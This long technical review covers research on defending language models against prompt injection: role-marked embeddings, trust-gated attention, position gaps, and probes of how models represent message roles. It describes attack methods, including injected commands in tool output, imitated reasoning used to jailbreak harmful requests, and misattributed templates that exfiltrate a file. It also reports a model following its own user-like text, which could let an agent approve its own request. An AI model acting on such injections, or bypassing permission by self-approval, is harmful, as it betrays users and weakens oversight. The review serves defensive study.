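Another way to bring roles into every layer is to control what each token can draw on. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, give every token a trust level. System text, user text and the model's own output are trusted, tool output is untrusted, and the chat template's own tokens form a third class. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately, and each head learns how much to reduce its attention from one class to another. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their trust levels, token $i$ pays token $j$ the share

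$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m \sigma(g_{c_i,c_m})\, e^{s_{im}}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the learned number $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives a user's request and an injected order the same score. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request receives 91% of the attention and the order 9%. Role vectors can produce a similar effect through the part of the attention score that depends only on the two tokens' roles. Here that part is a number the model learns directly, and the original weights stay frozen.

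Shilov and colleagues trained the gates with the same injected examples and preference objective as SecAlign, a defence that leaves the architecture unchanged. On Llama 3.3 70B, the gates add 46,080 trainable parameters, while SecAlign trains 349 million. SecAlign protected the model nearly as well as the gates against fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test in which a model uses tools to complete office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 2.1% with SecAlign and to 0.9% with the gates. Under attack, the model completed 63.9% of the user's tasks with SecAlign and 52.4% with the gates. On a related test, AgentDyn, the gates cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it.

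The gap was much wider on inputs unlike the training examples, which were all single exchanges. SecAlign's 70B model solved 92.2% of school maths problems when it saw only the problem, but 2.0% when a worked example came first, often because it answered the worked example instead of the final question. In conversations of three unrelated requests, it completed 43% of the second requests when the second turn included untrusted data, and sometimes continued the first task. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, in which a model treats whatever comes first as the real instruction. The gated model almost entirely avoided these failures.

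Shilov and colleagues conclude that restricting what training can change makes a model less likely to learn unintended behaviours. This is plausible, but part of the result follows from the design. When every token has the same trust level, the gates cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before. The maths prompts were entirely trusted apart from the template's tokens, so the gated model could hardly do worse on them than the original. The conversations are better evidence because they contained untrusted text.

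The comparison also changes two things at once. SecAlign's prompts signal roles by putting tool output under a separate role, while the gated model receives a role signal in every layer. Both methods freeze the original weights, but SecAlign's LoRA training adjusts thousands of times more added parameters. Training as few parameters as the gated model does, but without the trust levels, would show which difference matters.

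ASIDE did badly in this study. On GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model that OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions, rotation destroyed the ability to call tools. Shilov and colleagues tried several adaptations, and the best completed about 10% of AgentDojo's tasks. Richer training examples might have prevented this, because rotation forces a model to relearn how to read data, and single-exchange Alpaca tasks give it no practice in reading tool output.

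### A separate route to the system prompt

In *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, Li (2026) tested a different design and controlled for added parameters. Li inserted blocks into a frozen model. In each block, tokens after the system prompt can attend only to the system prompt, so text elsewhere in the input cannot compete for that attention. The blocks have no effect at first, and Li trained them on 50,000 general examples without targeted attacks. There were two control models. The first had ordinary feed-forward modules at the same layers, with the same number of parameters but no special access to the system prompt. The second used LoRA throughout the network.

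The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit constraints, and SysBench measures how well it follows a system prompt over several turns. The other columns show attack success rates.

| Version | IFEval | SysBench | Many-shot jailbreaks | InjecAgent | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 | 60.8 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 7.8 |
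| LoRA | 57.1 | 45.8 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Feed-forward modules | 61.7 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 71.6 | 7.2 |
| Route to the system prompt | 69.1 | 58.6 | 25.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |

Compared with the feed-forward control, the new route helped the model follow its system prompt and resist many-shot jailbreaks. But the original model resisted those jailbreaks better than any of the trained versions, so the route mostly limited the damage from fine-tuning. It made no difference on InjecAgent, where injections arrive in tool output. This is probably because the blocks strengthen the system prompt without marking tool output as data, and nothing in the training discouraged the model from following instructions in tool output.

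Li also tried ten placements of the blocks in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. A few blocks spread over the later layers generally worked best, and early or densely packed blocks did poorly on several tests. No placement was best on every test, and Li trained each version only once. The results still give some reason to doubt that a role signal should go into as many layers as possible. They can't be applied directly to AIR, because its vectors carry only a label, while Li's blocks bring in the content of the system prompt.

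### DRIP: a different shift for each word

ISE moves every data token by the same amount. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DRIP*, argue that this amount has to be large enough for the most command-like word, so it disturbs harmless words for no benefit. Their design calculates a shift from the token itself. A data token with embedding $e$ becomes

$$e' = e + (eW + b),$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. With $W = 0$, this is the constant shift of ISE. A word such as "ignore" can now move a long way while "river" hardly moves, at a cost of 4,096 × 4,097, or about 16.8 million, parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

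DRIP also has a second path from the instruction to the output. Before choosing each token, the model averages its usual final vector with the final vector of the last instruction token. An attacker's text in the data can't change this second vector, because the instruction comes before the data in these prompts and a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Liu and colleagues built their training examples from the SEP training set of 10,000 tasks, replacing its injected requests with requests drawn from the same source as the genuine tasks. The same sentence can therefore be an instruction to follow in one example and text to process in another. They prompted GPT-4o to write the replies without leaving anything out, so if the task was to translate a text, it had to translate the injected sentence too. They then used a second check to reject any replies that had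 obeyed the injection.

DRIP scored far above the other defences on Llama. Liu and colleagues report the share of SEP tasks in which the model answered the extra request when it appeared in the instruction and ignored it when it appeared in the data. DRIP reached 80.9%, SecAlign 31.9% and ISE 18.4%. The ISE figure means little, because that model had hardly learned to answer. It won 16.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 85.4% for the original model, and the ISE version of Mistral won only 1.6%.

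The ablations are more useful because each changes only one part of DRIP. All figures are percentages for Llama, and the last column gives the success rate of an attack optimised by a program.

| Version | SEP | AlpacaEval | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRIP | 80.9 | 83.9 | 1.1 |
| Same shift for every data token | 90.1 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| No second path to the output | 84.9 | 83.0 | 62.8 |
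| Original SEP injections | 81.0 | 85.0 | 69.9 |
| Supervised instead of preference training | 58.5 | 71.9 | 0.0 |

A constant shift like ISE's separated instructions from data better than DRIP's token-wise shift and was just as secure, so the constant shift can't explain why the ISE baseline was weak. The token-wise shift did improve usefulness, by seven points on AlpacaEval, as expected from the argument about harmless words.

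Robustness to the optimised attack required both the second path and the new training examples, which is consistent with the intermediate view. The attack succeeded 62.8% of the time without the second path, and 69.9% of the time when the model had the path but was trained with the original SEP injections. Liu and colleagues also credit the new examples with preventing the model from suppressing too much, but the AlpacaEval score was slightly higher without them.

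The table has no row for a standard network trained on DRIP's examples. SecAlign is the closest comparison, but it was trained on different examples. Switching from supervised to preference training raised the SEP score by 22 points with no change in the network, so such a network might well have closed much of the gap to DRIP.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues marked roles by skipping some position numbers between the system message and the user message, rather than by changing weights or layers. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token gets $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$. With $d = 512$, a system message that ends at position 7 would be followed by a user message that starts at 520. The numbering within each message stays consecutive.

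Llama's attention uses the distance between two tokens, so the gap affects every layer but changes attention scores only between tokens on opposite sides of the boundary. Distance is an ambiguous label, however, because two tokens 600 places apart could be in different messages with a gap between them or in the same long message. The experiments used short prompts, where this ambiguity rarely arises.

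The idea for the gap came from the shortcut based on position. Wang and colleagues had put general text before the real instruction, and the meaning of that text might have distracted the model. They therefore tried inserting only line breaks and, in another test, left the text unchanged but raised the instruction's position numbers. Both changes also made the model stop treating the instruction as privileged, so the model was using the position number itself as the role label. The gap is an attempt to make use of that reliance on position.

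They fine-tuned models with and without the gap on the same set of about 2,300 harmless examples. A third version also trained the embeddings of the reserved delimiters, to test whether a better delimiter would work as well as the gap. The last column gives results for training with ordinary position numbering and added examples in which the system and user contents were swapped. The figures are robust accuracy for Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

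| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained delimiters | Position gap | Swapped examples, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

Training the delimiters hardly helped. The position gap, which marks the boundary between roles more clearly, nearly doubled robust accuracy on the extraction attacks, and raised it from 70% to 92% on another model, Gemma 2 9B. The model's accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. But training on swapped examples, which showed the model that a task could appear in either role, matched or beat the gap on every attack. On hijacking, the swapped examples added 39 points, compared with 4 for the gap.

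The two remedies also worked together. When Wang and colleagues trained on the swapped examples and then put general text before the key instruction, models with the gap did better than models without it on all the attacks, for both Llama and Gemma. They also did better than a model whose training included examples of such inserted text. Of the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to varying the role signal and the examples independently. It favours the intermediate view, because better examples gave the larger gain and a stronger signal still helped afterwards.

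The test is narrow, covering one family of password-checking tasks with a single training run reported for each setting. A gap of 512 helped much less when Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline for DRIP. On the SEP test, Llama scored 19.7% with the gap, compared with 21.4% for the original model, and Mistral scored 28.1%, compared with 20.0%. Both models also became less useful, so the training may have caused the weak results, as it probably did for their ISE baseline.

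## Measurements inside models trained with role-marked embeddings

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model ignored an injection because it recognised where the text came from. Zverev and colleagues therefore examined their trained models' activations (the vectors each layer computes for each token). They focused on the standard, ISE and ASIDE versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and report essentially the same findings for their other models.

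### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one activation at a time. For an activation $h$ it calculates

$$w \cdot h + b,$$

and predicts "instruction" if the result is positive and "data" if it is negative. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some activations and test them on others. (The extra requests in the SEP test are also known as probes, but they have nothing to do with these classifiers.) High accuracy means that role information is present at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can read. It doesn't mean that the later layers read it. A probe might detect whether an email uses British spelling, even if the model's reply never depends on the spelling.

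Causal interventions test whether a model uses a signal. Researchers change the signal inside the model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. One common form is activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used both methods on ordinary chat models and got different results. In one pair of prompts, the user told the model either to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarise a note containing the same words. Both versions were user messages, so the probe had to detect what the user wanted done with the text rather than who wrote it. Some prompts put the words in quotation marks, and the hardest test reversed the link between quotation marks and the correct answer that held in the probe's training examples. The probe still scored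 a randomly chosen instruction higher than a randomly chosen piece of data about 92% of the time, for both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and patched a single number between them, the activation's coordinate along the direction that separates instructions from data. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen, the patch never changed the model's choice of tool, although a probe could already read the role there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. The late effect is harder to interpret than the early lack of one because both requests in each pair were genuine and so had the same role. The coordinate in these later layers must therefore have also carried some information about the tool.

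### Role information in each layer

For their probes, Zverev and colleagues prepared 517 difficult prompts. They started from Alpaca tasks and replaced the data in half of them with an instruction from another task, so that wording alone would not reveal a token's role. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 30% of the activations.

On the ASIDE version, the probe was 100% accurate before the first layer and remained more accurate than on the other versions through the rest of the network. On the ISE version, the probe also started at 100%, but its accuracy in later layers fell to about the same level as on the standard version. On the standard version, the probe could reliably separate instructions from data only after several layers.

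The probe scores perfectly on ISE and ASIDE at the start because the software has already changed the vector of every data token, and the probe only has to detect that change. These scores are therefore not evidence of anything the models learned. The standard version makes no such change, so before the first layer the probe can use only the choice of words. Half of the prompts still contained ordinary data, so a probe that recognised instruction-like wording could score about 75%, assuming that the two halves contributed equal numbers of data tokens.

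Probe accuracy in the later layers is more informative, because by then the network could have discarded the mark. Kariyappa and Suh based AIR on the hypothesis that a role signal supplied only at the input becomes less effective as it passes through the layers. The decline in ISE fits their hypothesis. But ASIDE also supplies its mark only at the input, and the probe still detected it accurately in the last layers, so the signal can persist without being repeated in every layer.

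Probe accuracy did not predict behaviour well, however. The standard Llama 3.1 still answered 47% of the injected requests that counted towards its SEP score, even though a probe could identify the data tokens from its activations. ISE raised this model's SEP score by 13 points, but the probe was about equally accurate on the later layers of both versions. Perhaps the early layers of the ISE version used the role vectors before those vectors faded.

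The probe on the standard version may also have relied on a token's position rather than its role. The training template puts the instruction before the data, so position largely reveals role, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models rely on position. Yu and colleagues checked for this by giving their surface-feature classifier the token's position. A similar check on the ASIDE prompts, with the data sometimes placed first, would show how much of the probe's accuracy on the standard version came from the headers.

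### The instruction direction

A model might encode that a token is data and still process it as a command. To test for this, Zverev and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that represents "this is an instruction". They used the instructions from Alpaca tasks as positive examples and the accompanying data as negative ones, took the activation of the middle token in each, and fitted a linear classifier with no constant term. They chose layer 15 based on classification accuracy. The direction counts as active on a token if the dot product $w \cdot h$ of the classifier's weights and the token's activation is positive.

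They then measured it on 1,000 SEP tasks with an injected request in the data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Data tokens on which the direction was active | Injected tokens on which it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12% | 39% |
| ASIDE | 5% | 15% |

Zverev and colleagues conclude that ASIDE suppresses false signs of an instruction in the data, even though neither version had seen an injection in training. But when they fitted the direction for ASIDE, they rotated the negative examples, as the software would in a real application. The classifier could therefore succeed partly by detecting the rotation, in which case a rotated token would get a low score whatever it meant. The classifier for the standard version had only the text to rely on, so the two rows of the table were measured differently.

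The percentages suggest that the ASIDE direction responds to both rotation and content. A pure rotation detector would give the same result for all data tokens, but the direction was three times as likely to be active on an injected token as on data tokens in general, about the same ratio as in the standard version. ASIDE reduced both percentages by roughly three fifths, so the reduction was proportionally no greater for commands than for harmless text. This would be expected if the rotation lowered the score of every data token by a similar amount.

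A cleaner test would fit the direction on both instructions and other text, each with ordinary and with rotated vectors. Rotation would then not help distinguish instructions from other text, so a lower activation on injected requests would be better evidence that the network had stopped processing them as commands.

### Giving an injection the vectors of an instruction

The embedding swap is the strongest of the four analyses because it directly changes the model's behaviour. Zverev and colleagues ran the trained ASIDE model on 1,000 SEP tasks and counted how often it answered the injected request. They then repeated the run, giving the injected tokens ordinary instruction embeddings. The text, the weights and the position of every token stayed the same, and the rest of the data kept its rotation. The model answered the injected requests almost twice as often after the swap.

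The rotation therefore affects whether the ASIDE model obeys a request, but the rotation of the injected words doesn't seem to explain the whole difference from the standard version. On the full SEP test, ASIDE answered 17% of the counted requests when they were in the data, and the standard version answered 47%. Doubling 17% gives only 34%, though the comparison is rough because the SEP score leaves out some tasks that the swap experiment counted. The words around the injected request were still rotated after the swap, and the model may have taken the request's role partly from them.

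Wu and colleagues' ISE models also became more vulnerable when their data carried the user's role vector, especially the model trained with attacks. A model seems to depend more on role marks after training that makes them useful, as the intermediate view predicts.

ASIDE's training always presented instructions with ordinary vectors and data with rotated ones, so an injection with ordinary vectors resembles the instructions this model was trained on. The swap therefore doesn't show that ordinary models follow injections because they lack a rotation. If someone fine-tuned a model on examples with all instructions in capital letters and all data in lower case, capitalising an injection would probably make that model more likely to obey it. This wouldn't show that other models are vulnerable because their instructions are not in capitals.

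### Whether the network undoes the rotation

To check whether fine-tuning had taught the network to cancel the rotation, Zverev and colleagues ran the standard and ASIDE versions on the same prompts and compared their activations at the last token after each layer. They used the cosine similarity,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1 \rVert \, \lVert h_2 \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They chose the last token because it can draw on the whole prompt.

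The similarity between ASIDE's activations and the standard version's rose from near 0 to a peak of 0.8 at layer 8 (an angle of about 37°), then fell to about 0.7 by the last layer. ISE's similarity to the standard version passed 0.9 at layer 9 (an angle of less than 26°).

Zverev and colleagues conclude that the model does not unlearn the rotation. The activations rule out a complete return to the standard version's processing, but the two versions became much more alike over the first eight layers, so the network may have undone part of the rotation's effect.

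The remaining gap is hard to interpret without a baseline. The versions went through separate fine-tuning runs, possibly with different learning rates, and even two standard models trained separately would have different activations. If their similarity were also around 0.8, the gap would not be evidence of a lasting role signal. A difference between two models might also be unrelated to roles. A better test would be to run the same ASIDE model on each prompt with and without the rotation and track how far apart the activations remain. The probe results are stronger evidence that the role signal lasts, since they concern the difference between instruction and data tokens within one model.

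### Measurements on attention gates

Shilov and colleagues made comparable measurements on GPT-OSS-20B after adding their attention gates. They used the role probes of Ye and colleagues, who put neutral pretraining text inside different role tags so that only the tags distinguish the roles. The probes are applied only to the tokens between the tags. Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it also identifies roles in real conversations, which are not in its training data.

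On harmless office tasks from AgentDojo, the probes often failed to recognise tool output in the original model and did much better in the gated one. When tool output contained an injection, the gates also lowered the probe's "user" probability for the injected tokens. These results have the same weakness as the instruction direction. The gates were active while Shilov and colleagues trained the probes, so tool text went through different attention from user text, and the probes could have learned to detect that difference. The effect is still less automatic than perfect accuracy at ASIDE's input, because the gates add nothing to a token's vector and can change it only by altering how the token attends to others.

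Shilov and colleagues also switched off some of the gates in the trained model. Most heads had learned to move attention away from untrusted text, but a minority had learned to do the opposite. The researchers suspected that these heads help the model notice injections, and tested this by asking the model to summarise emails and report any injected instructions.

| Active gates | Followed the injection | Reported the injection |
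|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that move attention away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that move attention towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The last column supports their suspicion. It also shows a drawback of the full design, which reported injections less often than the original model. A model that gives little attention to an order in an email has less to report to the user. The middle column can't show which gates prevent obedience, because even the original model followed fewer than 1% of these injections. Testing that would require a stronger attack.

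### Is the missing mark the cause?

Ordinary models could confuse roles because no role mark reaches the network, or because the network infers the correct role but does not act on it, or because it infers the wrong role. Evidence that a model trained with role marks uses them doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it comes from a model that receives the marks.

Probes on the standard Llama 3.1 detected role information within several layers, so the network is unlikely to lack access to it. This weakens the impossibility argument of Pant and colleagues, which is based on the unmarked input of a standard model.

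Yu and colleagues also intervened in an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B without retraining it. At layer 24, they looked for activations that were further towards "instruction" than is normal for harmless prompts, and pushed them back along the same direction. Attack success on their controlled tasks fell from 46% to 26%, and accuracy on harmless tasks did not change. A model trained without role-marked embeddings evidently still contains a direction that affects whether it obeys an injection. However, the push was 32 times as large as the excess it was meant to correct, so the edited activations ended up far on the "data" side instead of returning to normal. The intervention may have worked by suppressing commands in general rather than by correcting a mistake about the role. The effect on a smaller Qwen model was too small to distinguish from chance.

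Only a comparison between models trained with and without the role mark can test whether its absence causes role confusion. On the SEP test, rotating the embeddings helped after training on clean examples, but standard chat models scored even higher after training on adversarial examples, so lacking the mark is not enough to make a model fail.

None of these studies used the same probes and instruction direction to examine a standard model before and after adversarial training. If the direction became less active on injected requests, adversarial training would have produced the change that Zverev and colleagues attribute to the rotation. If it stayed just as active while the model stopped obeying, the model would have learned to resist commands that it still represented as instructions, and an attack in an unfamiliar form might succeed.

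## Observations of released models that use reserved role tokens

Researchers added ISE, ASIDE and the attention gates to models, which they then fine-tuned on small sets of examples. Released chat models provide a different test because their developers trained them at far greater scale and document formats that mark roles with reserved tokens. If reserved tokens and current chat training were enough to prevent role confusion, such a model should represent a passage under a tool header as tool output, however it is worded.

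### The formats that developers document

For Llama 4, Meta kept the structure of the Llama 3 template, including the role name "ipython" for tool output, but renamed some of the markers.

OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, use a format called Harmony. OpenAI documents seven reserved tokens for it. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header from the content, and 200007 ends the message. The role name in the header is ordinary text, as in Llama. For example, "assistant" is token 173781, from the ordinary part of the vocabulary.

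Harmony ranks five roles from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message contains what other formats call the system prompt, while the system message holds mostly fixed information such as the model's identity and the date. Reasoning uses the assistant role, with the "analysis" channel named in the message header. The header of a tool message contains the tool's name instead of the word "tool", so gpt-oss has to learn that all such names belong to the lowest rank.

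Alibaba's Qwen models follow the same pattern. In *refactor tokenization and update readme*, a code change for the first Qwen chat model, a reserved marker opens each message and the role name follows as ordinary text. A later Qwen configuration, posted by a Hugging Face forum user in *How to understand the special tokens?*, lists the same opening and closing markers as special tokens.

Reserved markers offer no protection if the tokenizer produces them from typed text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this weakness to SQL injection. Qwen's tokenizer originally treated a typed marker as ordinary text. Its developers consider that the correct behaviour but changed the default because it conflicted with common practice. The safe setting turns a line of code that prints the end-of-document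 marker into eight ordinary tokens, whereas the new default turns it into four, one of which is the reserved token. Guidance hosted by Mintlify describes the default as "potentially unsafe" and gives the setting that restores the old behaviour. This applies to the first generation of Qwen, and later versions may differ.

Users of a hosted chat service can't change such settings. Ye and colleagues explain that if someone types a role tag into Claude, the provider sanitises it, for example by passing the model several ordinary tokens instead of the real marker.

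In this documentation, Meta, OpenAI and Qwen describe marking roles only with tokens and don't mention a role vector for each token. OpenAI's rendering library for gpt-oss also suggests that the model doesn't use role embeddings, because it turns a conversation into a single list of token IDs, without the parallel list of roles that ISE and ASIDE require. Closed models are harder to judge, since their developers could add role embeddings without disclosing them, and formatting guides for customers probably wouldn't mention them.

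### Probes that learn only the effect of a tag

A role probe trained on real conversations could identify roles without detecting the tags, because the words alone usually reveal the role. For example, users ask questions, and reasoning models write phrases such as "the user wants".

To remove this clue, Ye and colleagues put 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, under each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This produced about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens per model. The five copies of a passage differ only in the effect of the tags.

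Position could still have revealed the role. In some models, a block of reasoning precedes the final answer in the same message, so the answer appears later in the input. To control for this, the researchers filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the other sequences.

For each layer, they then fitted a classifier that turns a token's activation $h$ into a probability for each role $r$:

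$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_q e^{w_q \cdot h + b_q}}.$$

A passage's user score, which Ye and colleagues call Userness, is the average probability of "user" over the passage. They score the other roles the same way. Most of their results come from a middle layer.

### When the tag and the style disagree

The researchers' case study was a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. With every tag removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under a user tag, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was only 2%.

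They repeated the test on four open models with 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's usual style. Then they put each conversation under a tool tag, as if it had come from a web page. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | User text: user score, correct tags | User text: user score, tool tags | User text: tool score, tool tags | Assistant text: assistant score, correct tags | Assistant text: assistant score, tool tags |
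|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

User text under a tool tag still had a user score between 76% and 88%, whereas the score would have been near zero if the tags had determined it. "Style" is meant broadly here, because the user messages differ from tool output in what they ask for as well as in how they sound.

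Ye and colleagues tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might track tags better. The results for reasoning are narrower, because all the models separated user from assistant text well but fewer had a distinct linear direction for reasoning, which was unusually clear in gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's reasoning models of that period also wrote their thoughts in a very recognisable style, which would make style an especially strong cue.

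### What the percentages hide

The tags have more effect than the table suggests, because probabilities change little near 0% and 100%. Suppose a probe chooses only between user and tool, and the tag and the wording each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of "user" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "tool"). A user tag adds 2, a tool tag subtracts 2, and user-like wording adds 4.

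| Wording | User tag | Tool tag |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +2, a user score of 88% | −2, a user score of 12% |
| User-like | +6, a user score of 99.8% | +2, a user score of 88% |

Changing the tag moves the log-odds by 4 in both rows. This lowers the user score by 76 points for neutral text but by only 12 for user-like text. The numbers are invented, but the second row is close to the real result for gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues also found that untagged text often scored between correctly and wrongly tagged text, as we would expect from this account.

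Information from the tag does reach the tokens, because the probes could not have learned anything from neutral text otherwise. But along the directions the probes use, the tag has less effect than the wording. Training did not push those directions to exclude the effect of wording, because the copies of each text in the training set were worded identically. Another direction in the same activations might reveal the tag regardless of wording.

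Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations, but this claim goes further than their evidence supports. To test it, someone could train a second probe on user-like, reasoning-like and tool-like text, with each kind of text placed under every tag. If that probe also failed to identify the tag on new text, the claim would be much more convincing.

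### Tags can change behaviour when the words are identical

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for style by placing the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and comparing the activations of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two.

Seven of those models could also report which messages were their own. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% if the text was in an assistant message and at most 7% otherwise. The researchers then edited the activations of six of the seven models. In each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated assistant text from user text, and replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with the values from the user version. The rate of "you" fell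 to 7% or less in all six models. Editing random directions had much less effect.

This is causal evidence that a released model can use a tag to identify who wrote a text. One of the six was gpt-oss-20b, which recognised its own messages after reasoning about the question. The same model gave a high reasoning score to text under a user tag in the gardening test, so a dominant style cue doesn't prevent it from using the tag for another purpose.

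The finding is less reassuring about prompt injection. Even in the models that distinguished their own messages, the user and system versions were close together. Li and colleagues did not compare user messages with tool output, which a model must tell apart to resist instructions injected through an email. They also did not test text whose style conflicted with its role tag. Chat training may teach models to distinguish their own messages unusually well, because it trains them to write assistant text but not user text.

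The boundary between user and assistant text can fail even in ordinary use. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and, in a later turn, follows it as if the user had sent it. An agent that needs a person's permission before it acts could therefore end up approving its own request.

### Role scores and successful attacks

A misleading score would matter little unless it were connected with what the model does, and Ye and colleagues used two kinds of attack to look for that connection.

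The first experiment used harmful requests followed by text that imitated the model's reasoning and argued for compliance. An automatic rewrite that kept the argument but removed the characteristic style cut the average success rate across six OpenAI models from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original imitations had a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten imitations. Among 626 attempts grouped by reasoning score, 9% succeeded in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

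An experiment on ordinary prompt injection used an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same but appeared in 212 different templates, many of which misstated where the text came from. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by user score. In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

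The templates that claimed to be from the user might simply have been more persuasive. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that allowed for the claimed role. With $u$ as the command's user score, the log-odds of success were

$$-2.16 + 6.01\,u$$

for templates that claimed to be from the assistant. A user claim added 0.84 and a tool claim subtracted 0.64. For an assistant claim, this implies a success rate of about 10% at a user score of 0 and 70% at a user score of 0.5. The score therefore predicted success even among templates that made the same claim.

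All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually vulnerable. In an earlier test with plain injected commands, it followed 26% of them, while the other five OpenAI models followed between 0% and 2%. The relationship may be weaker in models that rarely follow injected commands.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares ways to detect injections. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, tried an adapted role probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

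| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, though the difference on Gemma was small. A detector that measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks. The probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured resemblance to a user message. The external text was inside the user message, under a plain heading, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tool tag would have changed the score. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also have differed in length or wording.

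### Position and the system role

The system role seems to depend more on position than on style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. The system score was close to 100% for untagged text at the very start and fell as the text went on. The real system message scored about 5%.

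This matches the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user messages, the ratio of system score to user score predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which instruction the model would follow. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.59.

However, the test put the system message in an unusual position. In OpenAI's examples, the system message comes first and contains much the same text each time, so a model could learn to identify it by position without using its tag. An application's instructions go in the developer message, which was not among the five roles Ye and colleagues probed. A probe for the developer role would be more relevant to security, because those instructions vary between applications.

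### Does the misread role cause the obedience?

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated parts of the study on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction. He then asked whether the probe's score reflects a cause of the model's behaviour or only something that correlates with it.

He tried to change the score without changing any text by pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction. At the same score of about 93%, imitation reasoning in the original style succeeded 75% of the time and the plain version 25%. The method was too weak to settle whether the score matters, because pushing along a direction he had built specifically to change compliance also hardly affected the success rate. The gap between the two styles therefore doesn't prove that the score is irrelevant.

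A stronger intervention replaced the activations of the stylised text with those of the plain version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Mogford also reports evidence suggesting that the probe's direction is not the cause. About 95% of the difference between stylised and plain activations lies outside the role directions, and the probe's score no longer predicts success when style is held fixed. He used only 16 harmful requests and regards the question as open.

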